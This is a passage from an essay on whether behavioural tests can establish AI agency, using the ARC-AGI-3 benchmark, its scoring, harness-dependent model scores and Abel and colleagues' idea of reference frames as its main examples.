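Cherep and colleagues call for automated ways to infer a strategy from a sequence of actions, for realistic environments that experimenters can alter one feature at a time, and for studies of agents that adapt to one another. In earlier work, they intercepted web pages on their way to shopping agents and changed details such as prices and ratings. The agents were much more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were. Because the experimenters controlled the changes, they could attribute the agents' choices to particular features of the page.

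They regard looking inside a system as a complement to behavioural tests. It can support strong claims about causes within the system, but they think those claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across many environments. Behavioural tests can find a pattern, and interpretability researchers can then investigate how the system produces it. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found the attraction to keys from behaviour. The next step would be to look for an internal state that produces it and see whether changing that state makes the model walk past keys.

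This is a convincing case for better tests, but it doesn't show that behaviour can settle what an agent is. Researchers would still need an independent account of agency to know whether a test detects it. Cherep and colleagues also treat both the property being tested and the test itself as functions of a system's policy, so none of their tests could distinguish the vacuum cleaner with the map from the one with the lookup table.

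## Unfamiliar games and the question of which system is flexible

GPT-OSS-20B's instructions explained what every symbol in the grid stood for and gave it a square to reach. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press one of a few keys or click on a square. By watching what changes, the player has to work out what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned so far.

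This is close to a direct test of behavioural flexibility. The foundation tells every model that its goal is to win, so the goal stays the same while the actions needed to achieve it differ from game to game. A model is unlikely to win by luck, because the foundation aimed to reject any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, though some first levels are easier than that.

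Preparation would be enough to win if players could see the games in advance. The same moves always have the same results, so a program that replays recorded human moves wins all 25 public games. The foundation released such a program, in effect a small lookup table, to demonstrate this. Official scores therefore come from hidden games, with 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for the foundation's competition.

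### Winning in few moves

The foundation built the games to measure something other than agency. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it wants to know how far current systems are from that. So it assumes that the player is an agent and counts how many moves the player needs. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI's score for that level is

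$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on how much it can gain by beating the human. Taking twice as many moves earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

A player that won every level but took five times as many moves as a human would be very flexible, yet it would score only 4%. A rat would presumably score zero and be no less of an agent. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system isn't an agent, though a high score is good evidence that it is flexible.

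The foundation also lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, because the player has to work out which states are worth reaching. But the player only has to discover what counts as winning. The foundation supplies the instruction to win, just as Arghal and colleagues supplied the instruction to reach G.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how the foundation selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

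### From 0.5% to 100%

No leading model could play the games when the foundation released them in March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April version of the foundation's paper. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, quadrupling the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead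 of cutting them off.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the technology site Paktechstan, gives newer figures from results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard or similar minimal harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
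| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a short line could record which objects to lengthen or shorten and in what order. The foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

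ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### One model with two scores

The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so neither figure describes the model alone. A language model by itself takes in and produces text, so it can't play a game until some software sends it the grid and carries out its moves.

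Both the software and the model contributed to Astra's high score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the same two memory features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much less. When OpenAI tried them in July, they raised that model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the easier public games.

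It is probably a mistake to divide the credit for the higher score between the model and the adapter. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score on hidden games from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. Giving Astra the adapter then added 37.2 points. These figures don't show that the model accounts for 60% of the total gain, because the effect of each change depends on the other, just as the area a rectangle gains from extra length depends on its width.

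A fairer question is which system we want to know about. OpenAI points out that the harness used for Sol's official score discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. A person who forgot her thoughts after each move and had only brief notes would also play badly. The human testers could use their memories, so the adapter seems better for comparing the model with people. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) likewise compares people with whole AI agents made of several modules, so that a lack of senses or limbs doesn't count against a system's intelligence. But the Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's.

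If memory belongs to the system, the harness's designers might seem to belong to it too, as the thermostat's designers did in *Discovering Agents*. Sometimes the designers clearly supply the flexibility. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games. In one version of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, the strategy that people had worked out for other games was useless, and the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

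François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, would exclude harnesses built for it or containing knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This suggests that we can tell whose flexibility a score shows by asking when the information about a game entered the system. A replay program contains all of that information before the game begins, while a general memory starts with none and can acquire it only through playing.

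Some cases fall in between. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes entries in the foundation's contests as purpose-built. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs' entry won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the Standard harness. Its designers hadn't seen the hidden games, but they knew what sort of games to expect. So similar scores may reflect different amounts of human preparation.

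Tools can also come from either the designers or the model. In a further trial, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for fighting and one for predicting patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. These programs were outside the model, but they didn't exist until it started playing. It would be odd to credit them to the designers just because the designers provided somewhere to run them.

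### Agency relative to a frame

For Abel and colleagues, choosing which system to consider is only the first of four choices that any claim about agency depends on. They take four properties from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent and argue that an observer has to settle something in advance to find each one:

- *Individuality* requires a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
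- *Being the source of one's actions* depends on which variables the observer includes. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down isn't the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats, but the observer can only distinguish them with a causal model that contains the right things.
- *Having goals* depends on what makes a goal meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
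- *Adaptivity* depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and call the set of them a reference frame. Their argument supports a weaker conclusion, that the question is incomplete until someone makes the choices. Some choices are better than others. For example, an observer who included the wrecking ball could predict the wall's fall better than one who left it out. Abel and colleagues point out that a goal under which every outcome is equally good fits anything a system does, but this means the goal can't be used to predict what the system will do. The two verdicts on adaptivity don't conflict, because the same system can have a fixed rule and varying outputs.

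The argument about boundaries is stronger for machines than for living things. Abel and colleagues say that an observer has to decide what counts as the system, but a biologist could reply that a bacterium sets its own boundary by building a membrane. Astra has nothing like a membrane, and engineers draw the line between the model and its stored notes wherever they find it useful.

Abel and colleagues don't formally define a frame or prove that agency depends on one. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's idea of asking which description is most useful. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agenthood relative to choices such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It suggests handling this relativity by comparing systems only when those choices match. The Standard harness takes much the same approach to comparing companies'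 models.

Frame-dependence does not defeat behavioural tests. Judging a machine by its internal organisation also requires deciding what is internal, including whether the server that stores Astra's notes is part of the machine. But testers do need to specify which system they tested. "Astra is flexible" is too vague, but "GPT-6 Astra, with its own notes and maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on 55 hidden games" is a definite claim that anyone with the games could check.

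It does raise a problem for behaviourism about agency. The model, the model with its memory, and the model with its memory and programmers are three overlapping systems, each with its own policy. If the last two both behave flexibly, a behaviourist seems to have to count two agents where most people would count one, just as a person and the same person holding a stick would be two. Counting only the smallest system that still shows the flexibility solves the stick case, since the person is just as flexible without the stick in most situations. But it doesn't give a sharp boundary here, because Astra is much less flexible without the adapter's memory, though far from helpless.

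### Who chooses the games

Anyone who calls a system flexible also has to say in which environments, since no system is flexible in all of them. If a player follows a fixed rule, someone who knows the rule can design a game that the player will lose, for example by rewarding any first move except the one the player will make.

The foundation tried to make its games differ from one another. As a practical check, it asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If *L* is the length of a program, two games are too similar when

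$$L(A\text{ and }B)\le\tfrac12\left[L(A)+L(B)\right]$$

This check catches only near-duplicates. Suppose two games each need a 1,000-line program, and the programs share 900 lines. A joint program needs 1,100 lines, only 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed separately, so the games pass. The check can't show that success in 55 games would carry over to a very different one.

The games are also alike by design. They rely only on ideas that the foundation considers basic for humans, such as objects, simple geometry, gravity and the pursuit of goals. Nothing happens until the player moves, so no ARC-AGI-3 game tests whether a system can handle a target that moves while the system is acting, as a torpedo must when a ship turns.

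Keeping only games that people can solve makes sense for measuring how far a system is from human intelligence. A test of agency that did the same would risk the chauvinism that Wong finds in the architectural approach, because it would favour systems that are flexible in the ways people are. To find out whether a vacuum cleaner is flexible, a tester should try it in a varied sample of homes, including some that its makers have never seen.

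Keeping games hidden doesn't guarantee that they are unfamiliar. The foundation believes that developers' models had learned, by accident or design, from many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmarks' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although they weren't in the prompt. For this reason, the foundation made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on millions of invented games in the same format.

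Two models could therefore make the same moves in a game, one because it had practised on something very similar and the other because it had worked the game out. A tester who wants to predict how well they will play a different kind of game needs to know what their makers trained them on.
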